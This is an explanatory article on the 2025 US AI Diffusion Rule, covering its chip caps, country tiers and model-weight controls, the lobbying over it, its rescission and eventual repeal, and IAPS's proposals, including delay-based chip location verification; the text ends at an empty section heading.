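# Peter Wildeford on the AI Diffusion Rule and Its 2025 Rescission

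## The January 2025 rule: country tiers, chip caps and model weights

Peter Wildeford is a forecaster and AI policy researcher who co-founded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, and later became head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a Washington advocacy group. MATS, a research training programme, lists Wildeford as a top-20 forecaster on the prediction platform Metaculus. Wildeford's newsletter appears to have started around the end of January 2025, about two weeks after the US government published the AI Diffusion Rule.

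The AI Diffusion Rule was an export control, a legal limit on sending a good or technology abroad, which governments usually enforce by requiring a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued it in the last days of the Biden administration as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave most exporters until 15 May to comply. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy and added a new control on the export of trained AI models. The limits never came into practical force. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its officers not to enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

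### Why the controls fall on chips

A trained AI model consists of numbers called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Training sets these numbers through an enormous number of calculations. The computing power for training, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips, and training the largest models takes thousands of them working together for months.

A government that wants to slow the spread of such models can control little besides chips, which have to be physically shipped. As BIS pointed out, model designs are often public or can be reverse engineered, and a stolen file of weights can be sent anywhere instantly.

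BIS had required a licence to export advanced chips, and the equipment that makes them, to China since October 2022. In October 2023 it extended the requirement to more countries, including several Gulf states, and to buyers anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent company was in China or another state under a US arms embargo.

Most of the world still needed no licence, so BIS did not routinely see who was buying. A reseller or front company in an uncontrolled country could order chips openly and pass them on. BIS cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in such places to buy controlled chips. Moving chips, or remote access to them, from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one is usually called diversion. Remote access was harder to control because an export control applies when a chip moves, and a Chinese developer can rent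 time in a data centre in Southeast Asia without moving any chips.

Officials also saw reasons to allow chip sales to these markets. BIS argued that American developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad, and that the world would miss much of the economic benefit of AI if trustworthy foreign buyers could not get chips in large numbers. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to develop the most capable systems. The rule was an attempt at a compromise between these aims. It extended export controls, which had previously dealt with small numbers of chips going to a few destinations, to large numbers going almost anywhere.

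### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence for every export of an advanced AI chip to any country. Almost everything else in it was either an exception to that requirement or a policy for granting licences.

BIS decided which chips counted as "advanced" mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The worldwide requirement began at a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches if it performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16). The requirement also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they packed enough performance into a small area. Nvidia's H100, for some years the standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 15,824, more than three times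 the 4,800 threshold.

The licence requirement worked differently in practice depending on the destination. Commentators soon called the three country groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, names that do not appear in the regulation.

Tier 1 consisted of 18 allies and partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments had measures against diversion and whose firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company with both its premises and its headquarters in Tier 1 or the United States could buy chips without a licence or a cap, but the German subsidiary of a company headquartered outside these countries could not. An eligible company had only to sign a one-time certificate promising not to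 pass the chips to outsiders and not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model covered by the weight controls. The rental restriction was one of the rule's measures against remote access.

Tier 3 consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS left the existing near-ban on exports to them unchanged.

All other countries fell into Tier 2, including European Union members such as Poland and Portugal, as well as Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Most of the later objections came from these countries. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast called Tier 2 the real "game changer", since many of the countries in it had faced no chip controls before.

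### Caps, and the routes past them

An exception for small orders let a Tier 2 buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The chips had to come directly from the exporter and not through a distributor. The buyer had to certify that it was within the limit, and the exporter had to send BIS the certificate. A separate exception covered chips that private companies needed to develop, make or warehouse other chips, so that the rule would not disrupt the supply chain.

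Larger orders needed a licence and counted towards a cap of 790 million TPP for each Tier 2 country from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume in favour of approval until a country's licensed chips reached that total, and after that it would refuse. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Each application had to include a real purchase order, and licences generally lasted one year, which made it hard to reserve part of the allocation for later. A government could double its country's allocation by giving the US government suitable security assurances.

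The rule capped chip exports even to countries that the United States had no quarrel with. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, interprets the caps as BIS's admission that it could not police every data centre. With fewer spare chips in circulation, fewer could end up in China.

The caps were also meant to push buyers to apply for verified end user status (the regulation's term is "validated"), which gave a company advance approval to receive chips under stated security and reporting conditions. BIS offered two versions of this status.

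The universal version was open only to companies with headquarters in the United States or Tier 1. A single approval let such a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, but it could place no more than 25 percent of its total AI computing power outside the United States and Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power at home. An American cloud provider with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including up to 250,000 in Tier 2 and up to 70,000 in any single Tier 2 country. To use its full Tier 2 share, it would have had to spread the chips over at least four countries.

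The national version was open to companies from anywhere outside Tier 3, including Tier 2, but it covered one country at a time. Each company had a chip cap in each country, and the cap rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the caps so that an approved company's cluster would stay about twelve months, or one generation, behind the size BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

The regulation gives all these limits in TPP, which means little to most readers. Dividing by 15,824 turns them into H100s:

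| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Tier 2 country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National verified end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National verified end user, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National verified end user, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
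| National verified end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

*BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, from the law firm Perkins Coie, also puts the country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The company ceilings are so close to round numbers of H100s that BIS probably drew up the schedule in H100s and converted it afterwards.

The rule capped all licensed buyers in a Tier 2 country at a combined 50,000 chips over three years, but a single company approved as a national verified end user could have had 320,000 installed in that country by 2027. The company's allocation was separate from the country's cap. In an example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's licensed chips count against its host country's cap until the company wins this approval, and then no longer do. Several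 approved companies could have operated in the same country, each with its own ceiling. Describing the rule as "50,000 chips per country" therefore leaves out the larger part of what it would have allowed, provided that companies could actually get approved.

Applicants for approval had to show that they had no ties to the militaries or intelligence services of Tier 3 states and did not depend on advanced chips from those states. Twice a year they had to account for the chips at each facility. Their data centres had to meet the US government's security standard for highly sensitive cloud systems. The requirements included a ban on windows in the server core, though BIS deferred the main security requirements to January 2026. National applicants also needed an arrangement between their government and Washington, and had to explain how they would prove that their chips had stayed in the approved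 country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal takes to travel between the chips and a nearby secure server, because a quick enough reply can only have come from close by. This is an early official mention of location verification, the use of technical checks to confirm that a chip is where its owner says it is.

### The control on model weights

Chip caps do not stop someone from copying a finished model, so BIS also required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those whose developers do not publish the weights. It set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training compute. BIS accepted that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do but considered it a reasonable one, and said it would look at better measures if they appeared.

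The rule's technical notes describe how to count training operations. In a simple network with N weights, each item of training data takes about 2N operations on the forward pass, which produces an output, and 4N on the backward pass, which calculates the corrections. Training on D items therefore takes about 6ND operations, so a model with one trillion weights reaches 10²⁶ operations after roughly 17 trillion items. Developers could not avoid the threshold by training a smaller model on the output of an unpublished larger one, because the larger model's compute also counted if output from that single model made up more than a tenth of the training.

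BIS would, by default, deny licences to companies headquartered outside the United States and Tier 1. Companies headquartered in the United States or Tier 1 could keep weights anywhere except Tier 3, as long as the facility met the security conditions. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips made with American technology. BIS warned American cloud providers to be alert when a foreign company's US subsidiary rented their machines to train a model of this size, because the finished weights might go to the parent company without a licence.

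The rule exempted models with published weights. BIS knew of none above the threshold, and judged that for the time being their benefits outweighed their risks. Developers could train an open model further without bringing it under the control, using up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of a benchmark amount of compute, whichever was higher. The benchmark was the compute needed to match the best open model. Closed models trained on less than the benchmark were also exempt, because there was little to gain from stealing a model weaker than one available for free. As Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked* explained, the threshold would therefore rise automatically as open models improved.

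These controls did not restrict ordinary use of the models. A customer in Tier 2 could send questions to the most advanced American model over the internet, and a verified end user in Tier 2 could run such a model for customers, though it could not train one there without permission. BIS wanted more people to have access to the models' abilities while the weights and the largest clusters stayed in places it trusted. It also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread further.

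## January to May 2025: the case for the rule and the campaign against it

BIS allowed 120 days for public comment on the rule, so companies and think tanks spent the first months of 2025 arguing over limits that did not yet bind anyone. In the CSIS podcast episode *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), Gregory Allen of CSIS called the rule the Biden administration's biggest step on AI and geopolitics since the chip controls of October 2022.

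Wildeford does not appear to have published a verdict on the rule. Wildeford's recorded views concern its premise, that a government can slow AI development by limiting chips. In late January, investors sold Nvidia shares because the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released strong models that it said were cheap to train. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quoted Wildeford at the time as writing that the panic "does not reassure me that we will handle AI progress well". Wildeford was commenting on the public mood and took no side on export policy. Wildeford did not make a direct statement about export controls until September 2025, almost four months after the Trump administration had dropped the rule.

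### Why control compute at all

On 1 September Wildeford (2025) wrote on Bluesky that compute is the new oil: scarce, concentrated in a few countries, strategically vital, and controllable, because "export controls actually work". The post introduced an essay in his newsletter that also appears on the IAPS site as *Compute is a Strategic Resource*. Wildeford endorsed the essay, but Erich Grunewald, a regular contributor to the newsletter, seems to have written it alone, so the detailed reasoning is Grunewald's.

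The essay starts by noting that compute is by far AI companies' largest expense. OpenAI was spending nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries. The companies need chips to train models, run experiments, generate training data and serve users. For more than a decade, models trained with more compute have scored better on tests of reasoning. Grunewald admits that nobody knows whether this trend will continue.

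Demand for the best chips also far exceeds supply. Adjusted for inflation, a flagship Nvidia chip cost three times as much in 2025 as in 2020.

Compute can be controlled because so few companies can produce it. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the market for AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, including Nvidia's, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The United States and two or three allies can therefore cut off a buyer, which no group of countries could do with a widely produced good.

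According to both Wildeford's post and the essay, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. These shares are rough because they come from Epoch AI, a research organisation whose data covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity. They also partly reflect the export controls, as the essay acknowledges, so they are decent evidence that controls have an effect but weaker evidence that the United States would hold such a lead without controls.

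The comparison with oil is imperfect because a country without advanced chips can try to learn to make them, whereas it could not manufacture oil in any quantity. Chip controls therefore delay the excluded country, and the length of the delay depends on how fast it catches up.

The essay makes a good case for keeping advanced chips out of China, but it does not settle whether Poland or India should have faced the caps that the AI Diffusion Rule introduced.

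### What IAPS thought had gone wrong

IAPS addressed the rule more directly in two government filings. It sent the first, *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), to the White House science office on 14 March. IAPS estimated that DeepSeek was only about six months behind the leading American developers. It blamed the lab's success on "insufficient controls established in 2022" and did not think the current approach had failed.

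The history of Nvidia's H800 chip supports this. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's computing speed but had slower connections, and sold it to Chinese companies. The sales were legal until BIS closed the gap in October 2023, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also pointed out. DeepSeek said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its $5.6 million cost figure covered only the final training run.

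IAPS expected tighter controls to hurt Chinese AI companies more over time. AI companies already used an estimated 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models for customers, and newer "reasoning" models need more compute per answer. A Chinese company short of chips would have to choose between serving users and doing research. The shortage would affect its services immediately, even if its research suffered only later.

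This diagnosis is hard to disprove, because lagging Chinese models can be taken as evidence that the controls work and competitive ones as evidence that earlier controls were too loose. In DeepSeek's case, IAPS can point to the H800 as a specific and checkable reason, but that explanation would become less convincing if Chinese labs kept pace for years after the gap in the controls had closed.

IAPS's second filing, *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, responded to the rule itself. IAPS already expected the Trump administration to replace the rule, and described it in the past tense as "an attempt to steer AI diffusion". IAPS agreed with the aim of steering compute towards the United States and its partners. It thought the existing controls on China were working, but that repeated enforcement failures made them less effective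 than they could be.

IAPS argued that the restrictions worked, noting that the leaders of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had all acknowledged their effect. It also cited a January 2025 count by Epoch AI, in which only three of 29 known models trained at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, were Chinese.

The count measures how much compute a developer used, and is a poor measure of how good the model was. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used 37 billion of its weights on each of 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. Under the formula in BIS's technical notes, that comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵, six times as much. DeepSeek-V3 had alarmed Washington, but it used too little compute to be among the three. The count is good evidence that Chinese developers had less compute, but not that their models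 were proportionally worse.

As examples of the enforcement failures, IAPS cited chip smuggling and TSMC, which had reportedly made enough dies (the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits) for the Chinese company Huawei to build one million Ascend 910C AI chips, despite US sanctions on Huawei. Each 910C contains two dies, so that implies about two million dies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* gives the same number, citing government sources. RAND gave a more cautious estimate of at least hundreds of thousands of dies. One million chips is best read as an upper estimate, because some dies fail when Huawei packages them in pairs.

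Even half that number would be a serious failure. A 910C has roughly four-fifths of the raw speed of an H100, so a million of them would equal about 800,000 H100s, or sixteen times the basic cap for a Tier 2 country. But the rule's country caps would not have prevented it, because they limited where finished American chips could go, and Huawei had obtained its dies from a factory in Taiwan through an intermediary. BIS dealt with that problem in a separate regulation the same week.

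Smuggling is closer to the rule's purpose. *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), presents an estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That wide range shows how little anyone knew about the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* later added up the public allegations and reached almost 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Most of these allegations remain unproven in court. The two figures are also not fully independent, because part of Epoch AI's work draws on an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Fist.

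BIS had few people to stop any of this. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, said in a 2022 interview that the bureau had two staff in China to carry out inspections. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, which recalls the interview, adds that the bureau's budget had barely changed by 2025. A worldwide licensing system would have given it far more to check. The caps were meant to offset this by leaving fewer chips to divert.

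IAPS also warned that "overly broad or complex regulations" could hold back legitimate trade and strain relations with allies. It did not say outright that the AI Diffusion Rule had done so, but it evidently thought the design needed work, since it asked for a "streamlined" successor and in March had already wanted clearer criteria for entering Tier 1.

### The campaign against the rule

Nvidia attacked the rule the day it was released, and Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) described the company's opposition as unusually open. Nvidia's statement, quoted in The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025), praised the first Trump administration and called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Nvidia said the rule would restrict access to "mainstream computing applications"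 and threaten economic growth worldwide.

The complaint about mainstream computing was weak. The exception for small orders covered 1,700 H100s a year, which would have cost around $50 million at about $30,000 each. Few ordinary businesses buy on that scale. The limits mattered to cloud companies, governments and AI developers planning very large data centres.

Nvidia's economic argument was more serious, since a seller with fewer permitted customers may sell less. The effect on sales in 2025 would have depended on whether chips or buyers were in short supply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the ChinaTalk article, argued that the number of advanced chips was roughly fixed and that the big American technology companies could afford to buy them all. If so, the caps would mostly have changed who received the chips and left total sales about the same. Mowshowitz conceded that foreign money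 would matter much more if American buyers ran short of funds or electricity. The price rise that Grunewald describes suggests that chips were scarcer than buyers at the time, but the caps ran to 2027, and nobody could be sure that the chip shortage would last.

Nvidia also had reason to want many customers even when it could sell every chip. Google and Amazon, two of its largest buyers, design their own AI chips. New buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia would make Nvidia less dependent on companies that are trying to replace its products.

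Oracle, which rents out computing power, began its campaign before the rule was public. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, warned in early January that the rule would shrink the market for American chip companies by 80 percent and give it to Chinese competitors. Oracle had announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia a few months earlier. The rule's 7 percent limit for any one Tier 2 country was a real constraint for a company planning to build heavily in one of them.

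Microsoft also opposed the country limits, though it accepted the rule's security standards. According to *Trump's Nvidia decision puts spotlight on fight over chip exports*, an opinion article in The Washington Post, industry lobby groups joined the opposition, and some of the companies later supported limits on chip sales. Their change of position is understandable, because a cloud provider wants to build abroad without restriction but also competes with foreign companies for the same chips.

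The best-founded objection concerned the country groups. From the New World's *The Case for Undoing Biden's AI Diffusion* complained that the rule restricted dozens of friendly countries, including Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, and that critics debating the controls on China had missed this. David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, similarly complained in May that "almost 200 pages of regulation" made it harder for even close partners to adopt American technology.

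Supporters of chip controls largely conceded this point. In *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, a reply to Sacks, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) agreed that countries such as Mexico, Poland and Portugal probably belonged in Tier 1 and that a simpler rule might exist. But he objected to loosening controls for "partners" in general, as Sacks called them, because the buyers most eager for very large numbers of chips were Gulf states, which he did not trust to keep the chips from China. The rule could be made fairer to countries like Portugal without dropping controls on the Gulf.

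Other critics used DeepSeek to argue that chip controls are self-defeating. In *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025), John Villasenor wrote that scarcity had pushed Chinese engineers to use compute more efficiently, and that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. He argued that once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

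Grunewald answers Villasenor by name. Grunewald accepts that the controls pushed some Chinese companies towards efficiency, but denies that this left them better off. If having less compute were an advantage, Grunewald argues, governments would tax chip imports and companies would sell their chips, but they were all trying to buy more. A developer that finds a more efficient method can also use it on a larger cluster, so developers with more chips gain more from efficiency. This is a good answer to the claim that scarcity helps overall, but a weaker one to Villasenor's longer-term worry, because methods learned under scarcity stay useful after it ends.

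In any case, this dispute was about the controls on China, which the AI Diffusion Rule left unchanged. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was also criticizing those controls when he spoke at a trade show in Taipei in May. "All in all, the export control was a failure," he said, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia CEO backs Trump plan to scrap AI chip export curbs* (2025), adding that it had cost American companies billions in revenue. The companies did lose revenue, but they lost it in the Chinese market, so repealing every Tier 2 cap would not have restored any of it.

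Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, was the most prominent company in favour of the rule. In a comment of 30 April it supported the rule but asked for changes. It wanted the US government to let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres get more chips through agreements between governments, lower the limit on orders without a licence, and spend more on enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in a false pregnancy belly and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales" and told American companies to concentrate on innovation.

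The lobsters drew attention away from a stronger point about small orders. The certificate required for these orders would not have stopped a smuggler. One front company could have bought 1,700 H100s a year, equal to more than four-fifths of the cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3, and two could have bought the equivalent of the whole cluster in their first year.

Anthropic had a commercial interest too. It buys a lot of compute and competes with Chinese developers, so limits on foreign buyers could leave more chips for it and fewer for its rivals. IAPS sells neither chips nor models and says it accepts no funding that could compromise its research. Mowshowitz owns Nvidia shares and was arguing against his interest as a shareholder.

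### Could Chinese chips have filled the gap?

Glueck's warning rested on the assumption, shared by many opponents, that a country unable to buy enough American chips would buy Chinese ones. Villasenor made the same argument in another Brookings commentary that January. If the assumption was right, the caps would have driven away American companies' customers without reducing the compute available to foreign countries.

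China had few chips to offer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to customers in China. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Even if Huawei met that target and exported every chip, the total would equal about 480,000 H100s, slightly less than the basic licensed allocation for ten of the more than one hundred Tier 2 countries.

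Epoch AI's figures support the same conclusion. It equated the 300,000 H100 equivalents of allegedly diverted chips with a quarter of all the compute that China had legally imported or produced by the end of 2025, which implies a legal total of about 1.2 million. That total is about equal to the combined basic caps of 24 countries.

Chinese companies wanted those chips themselves. ChinaTalk wrote that each chip China sent to the Gulf would be one less at home, where there was already an acute shortage. The quality of China's chips was also an obstacle. A speaker at CFR's *Media briefing future US chip controls global tech race*, held after President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China, said that China did not plan to make a chip as good as the H200, which was already a generation old, for another two years.

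So the claim fails for 2025 and 2026, but it is harder to dismiss for later years. Chinese production was growing from a low base, and foreign customers who expected to stay capped would have had a reason to order early and help it grow. A government might also accept worse chips from a supplier it trusted not to cut it off.

CSIS feared a slower loss, in which Tier 2 countries would gradually build their own systems, good enough to end their dependence on Washington, rather than rebel. The exemption for published weights also gave these countries a reason to prefer open models. That risk did not depend on Chinese chip factories. But a country that switched to open models would still have needed chips to run them, and for the next few years most good chips would have been American.

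## May 2025: the rescission and the proposed replacement

The Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before exporters had to start complying. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) broke the news on 7 May, quoting a BIS spokesperson who called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule". Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which President Trump was about to visit, were lobbying hard for looser limits.

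BIS officially announced the rescission on 13 May in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The diplomatic complaint was the strongest, as even supporters of chip controls had conceded. BIS gave no figures for the harm to innovation.

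Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement "in the future", but gave no date or design for the replacement. The think tank FDD criticised this in *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025). FDD accepted that the rule was too rigid towards allies, but expected China to exploit the gaps in the remaining controls.

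Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the older licence requirements for China, Russia and certain Middle Eastern countries stayed in force. The rescission therefore mattered most to countries such as Poland and Malaysia, which had faced no licence requirement before January 2025. The Gulf states avoided the caps but still needed licences.

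### The guidance BIS issued the same day

The three guidance documents that BIS published with the announcement were not regulations, but they could still expose a company to liability. Many export rules apply only if a seller knows, or has reason to know, that a product is going to a forbidden user, and a seller who ignores a published warning sign will find it hard to claim it did not know. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) that the guidance had made AI exports riskier for companies.

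The document on smuggling listed signs that a buyer might be a front, including a bulk order to a home address, a customer that had received no such chips before 2022, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its own customers are headquartered outside China. BIS also advised sellers to check whether a data centre had the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. Ten megawatts would run about 7,800 H100s, since a server with eight of them draws roughly 10 kilowatts. These checks cost the government little, but they depend on sellers turning away paying customers.

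In the document on AI training, BIS warned that exporters might need a licence to supply a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the chips would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in China or another embargoed state. Since 2009, however, BIS had taken the position that providing computing power over the internet is not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). After the May announcement, National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* concluded that no US export control would restrict ordinary commercial rentals of computing power once the AI Diffusion Rule was officially rescinded.

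BIS's sharpest warning was about Huawei's Ascend chips. In BIS's view, Huawei had obtained them in violation of US export controls, so anyone who bought or used one, in any country, risked breaking a general ban on dealing in illegally exported goods, with penalties that include prison. The only exception was for testing a chip to find out what it can do. Opponents of the caps had argued that the caps would drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. On the day it lifted the caps, the administration also made it legally risky to buy from the main Chinese supplier.

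### From unenforced to repealed

BIS has since repealed most of the rule, but for eighteen months the rule remained law while BIS declined to enforce it. An agency has to go through a formal rulemaking to repeal a regulation, and cannot do it by press release. BIS wrote in the web version of the release that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF that it had "initiated" one.

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether the press release was itself a rule. The question mattered because agencies must submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can vote to overturn them.

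Commerce had argued that the release only began a process. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, issued on 12 May 2026, GAO agreed about the planned rescission. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was a final decision, since Commerce had no further step pending on it, and that Commerce had to submit the order to Congress. Meanwhile, the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

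The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule even though BIS was not enforcing it, because the government has five years to bring a case. In principle, a shipment made in late 2025 could have led to a penalty as late as 2030, although companies could argue that they had relied on BIS's announcement.

BIS had already tried once to replace the rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. The government's published agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule and create "a more streamlined framework" for the secure use of American AI technology abroad.

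The repeal came as part of a broader rule, mainly about remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. BIS kept the exception for companies that need advanced chips to make other chips, and it kept the worldwide reach of its controls on advanced chips made abroad with American technology. BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027 and could still revise it.

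### What IAPS wanted instead

Wildeford does not appear to have commented publicly on the rescission or personally proposed a replacement, but IAPS proposed one in its two government filings.

In March 2025 IAPS still wanted the administration to revise the rule. It asked for clear criteria for joining Tier 1, such as better enforcement of export controls, to give Tier 2 governments a reason to improve. In its later comment to BIS, IAPS set out goals for a "strong, streamlined successor". It said the United States should steer the distribution of American compute to keep its lead in AI, and that importing countries, including allies, should uphold US export controls "or face strict import limits". It also said the successor should protect the weights of important models stored abroad.

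Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a country's access to chips depended mainly on which list BIS had put it on. Under IAPS's approach, which would tie import limits to enforcement, Portugal could presumably get easier access by policing its resellers, and a close ally that tolerated smuggling could lose it. This might matter for places like Taiwan, which was in Tier 1 even though its largest chipmaker had reportedly made the dies for Huawei's AI chips.

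The approach would address much of the complaint about arbitrary tiers, but it would be difficult for U.S. officials to carry out. They would have to judge whether each country was doing enough and be willing to restrict a friendly country that was not. If they never restricted one, the threat of import limits would soon lose credibility.

IAPS's March filing describes how the government could get the information it needed. A task force led by BIS would include the intelligence agencies and the departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security. The intelligence agencies would map smuggling networks so that BIS could use its few enforcement staff where they were most needed. BIS would also run a whistleblower programme funded by fines on violators. This seems a cheap way to learn about smuggling, because smuggling usually involves resellers, shippers and data-centre staff, any of whom might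 report it.

IAPS also proposed piloting a central registry of who holds each chip, so that investigators who found one in China could trace it to its last lawful owner. Cloud companies would have to report their dealings with Chinese customers and how they verified those customers. IAPS also wanted controls on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market.

IAPS asked NIST, the federal standards agency, to write security standards for model weights that match the top two levels of RAND's five-level scale. The highest level is meant to withstand a determined attack by the most capable states. IAPS also asked for research into the technology needed to reach these levels, so it evidently did not expect developers to meet them straight away.

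"Streamlined" overstates the simplicity of IAPS's programme. It might spare ordinary buyers the rule's complicated caps, but BIS, cloud companies and foreign governments would have to do more. These measures also did not require abolishing the rule. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* also recommended location verification and a whistleblower programme, but as ways to "buttress" the AI Diffusion Rule.

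### How location verification works

IAPS asked NIST to commission a feasibility study of "delay-based" location verification, the signal-timing check that BIS had suggested in the AI Diffusion Rule. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It requires a trusted server at a known address and a chip that contains its own secret key, which outsiders cannot read. A check could go as follows:

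1. The server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip uses its secret key to produce a digital signature for that number and immediately sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip produced the reply, and records the time the exchange took.
4. The server multiplies half of that time by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

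If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because light travels 3,000 km in that time and the signal had to go there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. The true distance is shorter because the chip takes time to produce the signature and network equipment adds delays.

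If the server is in Singapore, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light and about 26 through fibre. The check cannot distinguish between Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta, but it does show that the chip is not in mainland China.

The method is harder to use near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to confirm that a chip was still in Vietnam. Ordinary internet connections may be too slow for that, even over short distances.

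Neither a slow reply nor a missing one proves that a chip has moved. A congested network can delay a reply, and the owner may have switched the chip off. BIS could reasonably treat repeated failures as grounds for an inspection, but it would still need inspectors to carry it out.

### Tampering, cost and privacy

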